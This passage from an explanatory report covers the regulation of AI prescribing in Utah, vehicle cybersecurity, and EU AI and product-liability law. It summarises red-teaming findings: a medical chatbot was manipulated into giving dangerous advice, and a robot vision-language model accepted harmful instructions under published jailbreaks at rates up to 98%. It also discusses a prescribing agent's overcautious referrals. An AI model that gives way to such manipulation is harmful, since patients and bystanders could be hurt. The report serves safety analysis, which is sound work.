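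The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The published results describe the sample as small but don't give its size. The confidence interval for the 91% would be about 86% to 94% if they reviewed 200 recommendations, and 80% to 96% if they reviewed 50.

A bigger limitation is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the agent had collected. If the agent failed to ask about a new symptom, or the patient didn't mention it, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too. High agreement shows that the agent reasons much as a doctor would from the same answers, but it doesn't show that the answers are complete. Independent doctors could test that by interviewing some of the patients without seeing the agent's notes.

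About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate. These results are encouraging, but doctors were checking every renewal before it took effect, so the results can't show how many incidents would occur without that check.

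The state's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic says it can tune the agent to approve more cases. It has a financial motive to do so, because a doctor's time on a referred case can easily cost more than the $4 fee. The change would help patients whom the agent refers unnecessarily, but the agent could also approve some cases it now rightly refers. Reviews of the more cautious version would no longer show how safe the agent is, so the state should require new ones.

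The state had even less evidence before the pilot began. In the company's main study, its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations, but the study did not cover renewals, and the company's own staff wrote it. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on renewals in advance. Doctronic could probably have obtained some without risk by running the agent silently on old renewal requests, as hospitals can do with a sepsis alert.

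### The licensing board and the state

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and new drug interactions and may adjust the dose. Without that review, patients might stay on outdated treatment "for months or years", according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, told AP that when he sees patients after six months, their health has often changed. For instance, a patient on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer.

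The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board's call. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check for other health problems. A patient can miss that visit even if the agent handles the renewal perfectly.

Officials refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was approving every renewal.

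That is a good reason to let the first stage continue, since it produces evidence at little risk. But it doesn't address the board's main concern, which is what happens once the agent issues renewals by itself. The board's objections would be better as conditions for starting the second stage. The state has moved some way towards this by setting up a joint working group with the board and commissioning an independent evaluation. The state should have involved the board before launch, because board members know from practice what can go wrong with a renewal, and most of them have no stake in the product.

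### Access, missed medication and health records

The state justifies the pilot by arguing that patients who can't renew a prescription may stop taking a drug they need. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of their area. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, and the agent could reduce that wait to minutes. Officials also cite an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year are associated with Americans not taking their medicine.

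The agent could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including cases where people can't afford the drug. The agent doesn't help someone who forgets her pills or stops taking them because of side effects. The Office says it has no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it plans to measure most outcomes in later stages. To show a benefit, the Office would need to show that patients who use the agent have fewer gaps in treatment than similar patients who don't.

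The hardest question for the state was whether the agent should be allowed to decide without seeing a patient's health records. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed. It doesn't reliably show that a blood test found failing kidneys, or that a specialist told the patient to stop the drug last week. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered three options:

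- **A requirement.** The agent could renew a drug only if Doctronic obtained the patient's records or she agreed to a free video appointment with one of its clinicians.
- **Encouragement.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other and record the reason if she declined.
- **No change.** The agent would continue without any new rule on records.

The Office recommended encouragement rather than a requirement. It argued that many doctors renew prescriptions in batches without studying recent test results, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. It also feared that a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate.

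The comparison with current practice is partly fair, since it would be odd to ban an agent for being as poorly informed as the doctor it replaces. But a pharmacist's emergency refill covers a temporary gap of about a month, while the agent can renew a drug repeatedly for 90 days at a time. The memorandum also concedes that records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is the agent's main purpose. And the 22% figure overstates how many people a requirement would exclude, because people without a regular doctor could meet it by accepting the free appointment. It would exclude only those who couldn't provide records and who also refused or couldn't attend the appointment.

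The Office also relied on the drug list, which it said excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file, answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that. It also proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. These precautions are sensible, but they undermine the claim that the list had already removed the drugs for which records matter most. A reasonable compromise would be to require records or an appointment for these drugs and only encourage them for the rest.

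### Patients who give false answers

Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that some critics fear people with addictions will lie to the agent to obtain drugs. The ban on controlled substances removes most of the reward for lying. The identity check also makes it hard to open several accounts, and the database check makes it hard to invent a prescription.

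Ordinary impatience may be a bigger problem. Suppose a woman runs out of blood pressure pills on a Friday. The agent asks whether she has had her annual blood test. She hasn't, but she says yes because she expects a delay if she says no. She may not think she is taking a risk. This is foreseeable misuse, and neither her identity documents nor her pill bottle would reveal the lie. Patients lie to doctors too, but a doctor with access to her records could see that the test was missing.

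Doctronic can reduce the temptation to lie by explaining why it asks each question and by making an honest answer nearly as convenient as a false one. If every honest "no" leads to a long wait, patients will soon learn to say yes. The agent could instead respond to a "no" by, for example, arranging a short renewal through a doctor and booking the test at the same time.

People can also manipulate the software itself. Security researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to spread vaccine conspiracy theories and recommend dangerous treatments, and said the flaws persisted after they told the company. Axios notes that the Utah service has some safeguards the public chatbot lacks. The Office replied that these safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the agent from dispensing controlled drugs.

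The reply is partly convincing. A fixed list of permitted drugs and doses can protect patients the way a robot's safety layer does, because it limits what the agent can do even if someone manipulates the language model. But no simple list can determine whether a permitted drug is still right for a particular patient, and evidence about typical users doesn't show how secure the system is against attackers.

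### Who else has to agree

Utah can suspend its own laws but not federal ones. The FDA's exemption for software that advises professionals doesn't cover an agent that prescribes without a professional. Doctronic argues that its agent practises medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell AP whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. In January, the FDA said the pilot was outside its purview, according to Becker's. By July, it would tell AP only that it had authorised no AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation safely. A former FDA chief counsel thinks the agency might defer to the states or eventually intervene.

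This uncertainty leaves a gap in oversight. If the FDA reviewed the agent as a device, Doctronic would probably have to show in advance that the agent was safe for its intended use. If the agent were a doctor, it would have to qualify for a licence. The pilot began without meeting either requirement. Bressman wants national standards modelled on medical training, and Utah is considering a similar plan, in which the FDA would evaluate an agent's training and the state would monitor a "digital residency".

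In July 2026, the company expected to automate renewals soon, but in October doctors were still approving every recommendation before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The contract's first year ends that month, and any extension needs the Office's approval. The state has not published the results of the independent evaluation it commissioned. It would be premature to let the agent issue blood thinners before those results are public.

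Utah has meanwhile allowed agents from two more companies to renew prescriptions. It has also allowed an agent from Nolla Health to diagnose mild or moderate acne in adults and write new prescriptions for certain creams. This is harder than renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen, but a mistake with an acne cream is usually much less dangerous than a mistake with a blood thinner. At first, two doctors must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions.

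Utah has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for medical AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license it. A state that relies on Utah's results should check which drugs and which version of the agent those results cover, and whether a doctor was still approving each renewal.

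## Deliberate attacks on cars, robots and medical systems

The researchers who manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot were looking for weaknesses. Security rules protect systems from people who do this with worse intentions by requiring developers to identify who might attack, block feasible attacks, and keep fixing flaws after release. Carmakers became subject to such rules in the years after two researchers took control of a Jeep.

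### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, WIRED described how Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had remotely taken control of a Jeep through its radio. They could affect its brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the report that closed the regulator's inquiry. The Jeep had a driver who could at least try to regain control, but a robotaxi might have nobody inside.

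The radio accepted commands from strangers because its makers had left a communications port open by mistake. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, wrote in a chronology for the regulator that an outside tester had found the flaw in January 2014. The company began building fixes into new cars in July 2014 but released no update for 2013 and 2014 model-year cars until July 2015, 18 months after the test.

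At first, owners had to download the update themselves or visit a dealer, according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*. NHTSA then asked for a safety recall, and the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles but maintained that the flaw was not legally a defect. In its recall letter, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, FCA US still told owners that a safety defect existed, using the wording federal rules prescribe.

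The label matters because American carmakers have to recall cars with safety defects. If a flaw becomes a defect only once someone exploits it, a company can leave it unfixed until then. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no attack outside research, even though some of the cars had been on the road for three years. NHTSA reviewed 30 complaints and field reports, 26 of them submitted after the article appeared, and did not confirm hacking in any of them.

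But a clean record is weak evidence that cars are safe from attack. Brakes wear out at different times in different cars, so early crashes can warn the regulator about the rest. An attacker, however, can wait and then strike many cars at once. If 5% of the 1.4 million cars were on the road, an attack that reached all of them would endanger 70,000 moving cars.

Lawsuits put little pressure on a company before someone is hurt. Four owners sued on behalf of all buyers, arguing that they had paid too much for vulnerable cars. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had produced no evidence that they had overpaid (Justia, *Flynn v. FCA US LLC*, 2022).

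### Rules for the whole life of a car

The UN forum that adopted the rules for driverless cars had already adopted a cybersecurity regulation in 2020. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer can't get a new type of vehicle approved without a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding, assessing and dealing with threats. An authority certifies this system for up to three years at a time.

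The manufacturer also has to assess the risks to each type of vehicle. It must consider a long list of threats, including false satellite-positioning signals, corrupted software updates, mechanics tricked into loading malware, and access points left over from development. The authority then tests a sample of the defences, concentrating on the highest risks.

After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks, report at least once a year, and deal with serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define. Fiat Chrysler would have struggled to defend 18 months as reasonable, since it had started fixing new cars after six. The United States does not apply the regulation, which belongs to the 1958 treaty, so NHTSA still relies mainly on recalls.

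Manufacturers can follow ISO/SAE 21434 to do this work. ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) describes it as a voluntary standard that covers a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning and does not prescribe a particular technology. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, states in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the standard's requirements correspond closely to those of the regulation. Krzeszewski (2025) reported in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that a second edition was in development in December 2025.

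### A threat analysis of headlamps

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through one of the standard's examples, a car's headlamps. The analysis starts by identifying what needs protection, which is the message that switches the lamps on or off. Only a genuine request should control them. If someone forges a message and the lamps go out at night, the driver may hit a tree.

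In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) distinguish five kinds of attacker: the car's owner, a workshop, a stranger with brief access, an analyst who buys the same part to study it, and someone working remotely. Even the owner can endanger others, for example by disabling a speed limiter.

Analysts then rate the harm from negligible to severe and the feasibility of the attack from very low to high, each on four levels. One way to rate feasibility is to add up points for whatever makes the attack difficult. Suppose a remote attacker could forge the headlamp message until the manufacturer made the car check that such messages are genuine. The assessment below is invented, but its points come from the standard's scale.

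| Difficulty for the attacker | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | One expert: 6 | Several experts: 8 |
| Inside knowledge | None needed: 0 | None needed: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 11 | 28 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low feasibility. If the harm is severe, the fix lowers the risk in the standard's example matrix from 5, the maximum, to 2.

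The manufacturer can avoid the risk by removing the wireless connection, reduce it with a fix like this one, share it with another company, or retain it. It would probably reduce the risk and retain what was left.

Feasibility replaces the probability in Learned Hand's formula because past attacks are a poor guide to how often people will attack in future. But feasibility ratings can be arbitrary. Breier and Hou show that two of the standard's three example methods rate every attack requiring physical access as very low, even if the manufacturer has protected the part badly. The third method, which assigns points, can give the same hardware attack any of the four ratings, depending on who attacks and whether someone has published the technique. A manufacturer therefore has to repeat the analysis when researchers publish new findings.

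Breier and Hou also examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven involved functions for maintenance or development, such as diagnostics or updates, and only four included an attack on encryption. A manufacturer that invests in strong encryption but neglects the security of its diagnostic and update tools may be protecting the part that is attacked less often.

### Altered road signs

An attacker can also deceive a car's perception without tampering with its electronics. In 2018 several research groups altered road signs so that image-recognition software misread them. Li and colleagues classify these early attacks as "white-box", meaning the researchers had full access to the software they were trying to fool. The attacks also targeted the recognition software, which is only one part of a car. A complete car may have a map that shows the stop sign, and it sees the sign repeatedly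 as it approaches. The experiments revealed a weakness in the recognition software, but they didn't prove that stickers on a stop sign would make a robotaxi drive through a junction without stopping.

Later researchers have carried out attacks without full access and have targeted other functions, such as tracking moving objects. But every attack from 2024 or later in Li and colleagues' table of visual attacks was tested on data from a simulator or a stored set of images, so it is quite uncertain how these attacks would work against cars now in service. Li and colleagues warn that many newer systems share the same underlying vision models, so one weakness could affect products from several companies.

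A low error rate on ordinary signs does not show that a car can withstand deliberate attacks. Suppose a car misreads 10 ordinary stop signs in a million. If an attacker alters one sign in a million and the car always misreads it, the error rate rises to about 11 per million, a change that road tests would hardly detect. Yet every car with the same software would miss the altered sign.

### Robots that follow spoken or written orders

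Companies increasingly build robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A model uses a camera image to determine whether and how the robot should carry out a request, so an attacker may be able to word a request in a way that makes the robot do something dangerous. Researchers call this a jailbreak.

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for measuring the problem. It covers 18 kinds of harm, from crushing a person to secretly recording one, based on robot safety standards, accident reports and other sources. It contains 590 images of scenes that a robot or car might face, each paired with a harmful and a harmless instruction. The model must answer each instruction with "okay" or "deny".

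Without an attack, five models refused 88% to 98% of the harmful instructions and accepted at least 95% of the harmless ones. The researchers then tried four published attacks on one of these models, a preview of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The table shows how often this model accepted harmful instructions in four of the six sets of scenes. The last column gives the average rate with whichever of two published defences worked better.

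| Scenes | Strongest attack | Weakest attack | Average of four | Average with better defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 98% | 1% | 43% | 37% |
| Robot arms, varied tasks | 37% | 3% | 17% | 10% |
| Robot arms, tasks with much contact | 99% | 30% | 60% | 49% |
| Invented scenes covering all 18 harms | 94% | 7% | 48% | 35% |

The two defences didn't make the model refuse harmless requests more often, but they offered little protection against the strongest attack in the driving scenes, which still succeeded 98% of the time with one and 100% with the other.

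These figures don't measure how often a real robot would hurt someone, because the model judged still images and no robot moved. A factory robot's safety layer might stop it from hitting someone, but not from doing other kinds of harm.

### The lack of a pass mark

Regulation 155 requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" but sets no minimum share of attacks that a car must resist. Each approval authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and must share them with the others before its first approval. The EU's AI Act also describes robustness in general terms.

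The benchmark results show why a minimum resistance rate would be hard to set. In the driving scenes, the same model resisted 99% of attempts with one technique and 2% with another. Whether a model met a 95% requirement would therefore depend almost entirely on which attacks the regulator included. Developers could also train their systems against the official attacks without making them much safer from new ones.

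Attackers can try more than once. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that resists 99% of attempts may therefore offer little protection unless it also detects repeated attempts and locks the attacker out.

A regulator could still set a useful minimum by requiring developers to test their systems against every relevant published attack and explain any that succeed. These tests wouldn't prove that a system was secure, but they would catch developers who had ignored known attacks. Independent red teams could then look for new ones.

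### Connected medical devices

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A company seeking the FDA's permission to sell one must submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing security flaws after release. It must have processes to keep the device reasonably secure, provide regular updates, and fix critical flaws as soon as possible. It must also list the device's software components, including open-source ones. If researchers discover a flaw in a common component, the company can use the list to find which of its devices it affects.

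In 2019, before this law, Medtronic recalled some older insulin pumps because an attacker nearby could have changed their settings wirelessly and given a patient too much insulin. The company couldn't fix the pumps with an update, so it offered patients newer models.

An attacker can also deceive diagnostic and dosing software without breaking into it. If someone alters the readings from a blood glucose meter, software that works perfectly may still recommend a fatal dose of insulin. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 15 authorised devices analysed were vulnerable to false data. A 2022 version of the eye-screening system IDx-DR was vulnerable because its camera came with a computer running an outdated version of Windows. The researchers identified possible attack routes from known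 flaws, which is weaker evidence than a successful attack on each device.

They also read the public summaries of FDA-authorised machine-learning devices. For more than 65% of the devices, they found either no description of how the manufacturer had assessed security risks or a method they judged inadequate. A company may have done more than its summary describes, and many of the devices predate section 524B. Still, a hospital that relies on these summaries often can't tell whether anyone has considered an attack through the meter or camera.

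Dosing software can include a safety layer similar to a robot's, which rejects readings that change implausibly fast and refers any unusually large dose to a doctor. These checks wouldn't stop every false reading, but they would make it harder for an attacker to cause a fatal overdose.

### The attacker's guilt and the developer's

When Fiat Chrysler announced its recall, it stressed that unauthorised remote manipulation of a car "constitutes criminal action", according to Auto Remarketing's *Fiat Chrysler issues recall for 1.4M units following hack report*. The remark suggests a broader objection to holding developers responsible, which is that an attacker freely chooses to hurt someone, while the developer only sold the product he abused. Similarly, if somebody cuts a car's brake hose, we blame that person, not the manufacturer.

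The attacker is guilty, usually more so than the developer, but the developer can also be to blame. A landlord who knows that the lock on a block of flats is broken and doesn't repair it has wronged the tenants if a burglar walks in, because the purpose of the lock is to keep burglars out. Similarly, under American negligence law, someone else's crime does not generally excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against it.

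An attacker who damages brake hoses has to reach each car in person and can damage only one at a time, and the manufacturer has no cheap way to stop him. The radio's open port exposed more than a million cars to people far away. Fiat Chrysler had known about it since January 2014, and the mobile network eventually blocked access to it within days, without owners having to do anything. By Hand's formula, leaving such a port open is hard to excuse even if an attack is improbable.

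This reasoning also limits what developers are obliged to do. Regulation 155 requires "proportionate" defences, and Breier and Hou accept that testing every component against every physical attack would be uneconomic. A carmaker can't be expected to keep out an intelligence agency that has years to study its cars. But it can limit the damage, for instance by giving each car different encryption keys so that breaking into one doesn't give an attacker access to the others.

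Altered road signs are a harder case. Someone who can put stickers on a stop sign could also steal it, and then human drivers might fail to stop too. A developer isn't obviously at fault if its car handles a missing sign as well as a careful person would. It bears more responsibility if its software misreads a sign that people can still read easily, because its design has created a danger that human drivers don't pose.

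### Disclosing flaws

Miller and Valasek gave Fiat Chrysler their research early enough for the company to prepare an update before they published. Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then informs the public.

Publishing an attack technique helps attackers. In the points system above, a technique that takes four months to develop scores 17 for time, but only 4 if others can copy it within a month. That difference alone can raise an attack's feasibility from low to high.

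But permanent secrecy would usually be worse. Other people may find the flaw independently, and owners can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. The Jeep case also suggests that private warnings may not be enough. Fiat Chrysler had one for 18 months without updating its older cars, but announced a recall two days after the article appeared. A reasonable compromise is to disclose by a fixed date that a flaw exists and how severe it is, but withhold details that would help attackers until most users have the fix.

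### How long a developer must keep patching

A fix protects people only once it reaches their cars. Fiat Chrysler mailed owners a USB drive containing the update, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015). By October 2015, only 38% of the recalled vehicles had the fix, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). The share reached 80% by July 2016 and almost 99% a year later, according to *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). Cars without it were less exposed than these figures suggest, because the mobile network had already blocked the long-range attack.

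Waymo, by contrast, updated its whole fleet over the air in less than two weeks after the school-bus fault. But an attacker who took over such an update system could reach every car just as quickly. Regulation 155 therefore lists false updates and blocked genuine updates among the threats that manufacturers must consider. Regulation 156 covers software updates.

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer's security duties last until no vehicle of the type is still in operation, which could be decades after the last sale. These duties may be hard to enforce, because an authority's power to withdraw approval is a weak threat to a company that no longer makes the model. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to a UN working party for guidance on the legal basis of duties after production ends and on which authority they concern.

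The cost per car also rises as fewer cars remain in use. If security support for a model costs $5 million a year, that is $5 per car with a million in use and $500 per car with only 10,000. Under Hand's formula, the manufacturer might eventually be justified in no longer writing new patches, but not in leaving the remaining cars open to attack. It could switch off the remote connections of cars that can be driven safely without them. A driverless taxi that needs its connection would have to leave service, and a patient who depends on an insulin pump would need a replacement before the manufacturer ended support.

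## European law on accidents, attacks and misuse

The car industry has separate standards for broken parts, situations the car misjudges, and attacks, whereas the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers accidents, attacks and foreseeable misuse in a single set of requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those requirements and removed factory robots from their direct scope. A second law, the new Product Liability Directive, determines who pays when a product injures someone, and it covers cars, robots and medical software.

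### Duties for high-risk systems

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces much of the amended text. Article 9 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The developer must identify the foreseeable risks of intended use, estimate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and revise the analysis with data gathered after release. It must then remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. ISO/IEC's guide recommends taking these measures in much the same order.

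The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". So a developer may have to consider what happens if a hospital's scheduling software starts sending requests that the developer's agent was never meant to handle. The intended purpose includes whatever the developer claims in its advertising, so it can't promote a use and later call it misuse.

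Article 9 probably requires a developer to reduce the risks of misuse as well as estimate them, because one paragraph requires it to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated. A developer might argue that it only has to estimate them, since another clause requires protective measures only against risks from intended use, but this argument is weak.

Before release, the developer must first set measures and probabilistic thresholds, then test the system against them. The IDx-DR trial did this. Utah's contract with Doctronic probably wouldn't have met the requirement, because it set no minimum level of agreement with doctors.

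The European Commission's *Article 14* requires AI systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, and stop it "in a safe state". A button that cuts the power to a two-legged robot wouldn't meet the last requirement, because the robot would fall over. Oversight only has to match the system's risk and autonomy, so the article doesn't require a person to check every decision.

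The developer must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone won't achieve much, and a warning about complacency probably wouldn't have kept Uber's operator alert for hours. But the word "effectively" gives regulators a reason to ask for evidence, such as how many planted errors the overseers catch.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and security, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for example with poisoned training data or inputs designed to deceive it. If it keeps learning after release, the developer must limit feedback loops. A sepsis model could create one if it learned from patients whom doctors had treated only because of its alerts.

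The security duty concerns "unauthorised third parties". A patient who talks a prescribing agent into a dangerous renewal is an authorised user. The developer would probably have to treat this as foreseeable misuse, but it can't ignore the danger whichever duty applies.

### Medical devices, machines and cars

An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The Act treats products differently depending on which of two lists includes the law that governs them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, moved machinery from one list to the other.

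| Product | How the high-risk requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Directly, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles | Through future changes to vehicle approval rules | None fixed |

Even for medical devices, the Commission may limit duties that existing law already covers at least as well. It must specify these exceptions by August 2027. This could save manufacturers from documenting the same risk twice, but patients would lose protection if the Commission treated two rules as equivalent when they weren't. For example, a general duty to test a device doesn't necessarily require tests on the groups of patients who will use it.

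The amendment was meant to keep the level of protection for machinery consistent with the Act's. For robots, however, its effect depends largely on the condition about outside assessment. A manufacturer that avoids this assessment by arguing that its neural network isn't "self-evolving" could also argue that the network isn't high-risk and that the new requirements don't apply to it.

Under the amendment, the definition of a safety component excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency, but a component still counts if its failure would endanger people. A company therefore couldn't use a similar loophole here by saying that a humanoid's balance controller is only there to help it walk.

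For cars, the Act mostly leaves safety to vehicle approval, which will include the UN rules for driverless cars. This is sensible because two authorities might otherwise reach different conclusions about the same braking software. The amendment also lets member states allow road tests to check whether high-risk vehicle systems meet the Act's requirements. A state must first adopt detailed rules and notify the Commission, whereas Arizona required nothing from Uber as long as a person sat in the car.

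### The delay

The Act's requirements for the high-risk uses it lists, such as emergency triage of patients, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

The amending law gives two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies meant to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to show "appropriate" accuracy without knowing what that meant, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the word differently. Some companies might have withdrawn useful systems to avoid the uncertainty.

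But developers can meet many of the duties without a standard, such as listing foreseeable misuse, keeping logs and choosing test thresholds in advance. Legislators could have brought these duties into force on time and postponed the rest. In the meantime, people remain exposed to systems that nobody has had to check in this way, although medical device and vehicle laws still apply.

The delay will also have effects after it ends, because a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A diagnostic system first sold in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2038, unchanged and exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but no such date applies to systems intended for private clinics.

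This exemption gives developers a reason to release products before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterwards, even if a redesign would make them safer. The EU could instead have given existing models a few extra years to comply, which is easier to justify than an exemption with no end date.

### What "appropriate" accuracy could mean

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general terms into requirements engineers can test. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, a developer that follows it can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. In July 2026 the EU still described work on these standards as delayed. The Commission must request standards that help companies comply with the Act and product law together, and must publish guidelines by August 2027 on combining the two sets of procedures. If standards remain unavailable, the Act lets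 the Commission write "common specifications" instead.

No single number could define appropriate accuracy. A sepsis alert that misses 40% of cases may still help if doctors keep looking for sepsis themselves, but the same miss rate would be alarming in a test used to decide which patients go home without seeing a doctor. A standard could specify how to choose the number. It might require developers to compare the system with the care patients would otherwise receive, test it on patients like those it will be used for, and show that the lower end of the confidence interval for its accuracy exceeds the chosen minimum.

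Until then, developers largely choose their own thresholds. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so a hospital can at least compare products. A published figure can also matter in court because it affects how safe people are entitled to expect the system to be.

### The new liability rules

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation to injured people. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, covers compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

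Member states have until that date to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The directive imposes strict liability, so the injured person has to prove only a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. Software now counts as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* points out that the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

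A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the test is based on the public's expectations, it protects pedestrians as well as a car's owner, whereas Florida's consumer-expectations test may not protect pedestrians. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, security requirements, and the effect of anything the product learns after release.

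Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first released the product. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from its own later update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The directive therefore gives carmakers and robot makers a financial reason to keep fixing products they have already sold.

### A clinical agent harms a patient after an update

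Suppose that in January 2027 a company starts selling an agent that sets doses of a blood thinner. In March 2028 the company releases an update. The new version can't read kidney results from one laboratory, which reports them in different units, and it treats missing results as normal. A woman with failing kidneys gets a full dose instead of the half dose she needed, and suffers a serious bleed.

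The directive applies because the company first sold the agent after December 2026. The company can't defend itself by showing that the original version read the results correctly, since the update was under its control. Laboratories commonly use different units, so the situation was also foreseeable.

The woman doesn't have the company's code or test records. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her kidney results, the unchanged dose and the date of the update, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

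The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The AI Act's postponement makes this presumption harder for her to use, because the Act's high-risk requirements don't yet apply to the agent in March 2028. She would have to rely on medical device law or another route. Even if the injury happened in 2029, the agent would be exempt from those requirements unless its design had changed significantly.

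Causation may be the hardest part to prove. If 2 in 100 patients like her have a serious bleed each year on the correct dose and 6 in 100 do on the full dose, about two thirds of the bleeds among patients on the full dose are due to the error. If the full dose raised the figure only to 3 in 100, the share would be one third, and she would struggle to prove that the error caused her injury. But once she has established the defect, the court presumes causation if the injury is of a kind that typically results from it. The company can rebut this presumption, which would be easier if the figure were 3 in 100 than if it were 6.

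If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court can then presume the defect or link, which the defendant can again rebut. This matters for learned systems because even an expert with full access may be unable to explain why the agent chose a particular dose.

The result could change if the injury had a different cause:

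- **Attack.** A criminal changes her kidney results through a security flaw that the company had failed to fix. The company's liability to her doesn't shrink because someone else committed a crime, although it can try to recover the money from him.
- **Misuse.** She tells the agent that she has had a blood test when she hasn't. The agent may still be defective if its developer should have expected such answers and checked them, but a court can reduce her compensation if she was at fault.

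The hospital generally isn't liable under the directive unless it substantially modified the agent. She might have a separate claim against it under national law, for instance if its staff noticed the results were missing and did nothing.

### Does strict liability deter useful agents?

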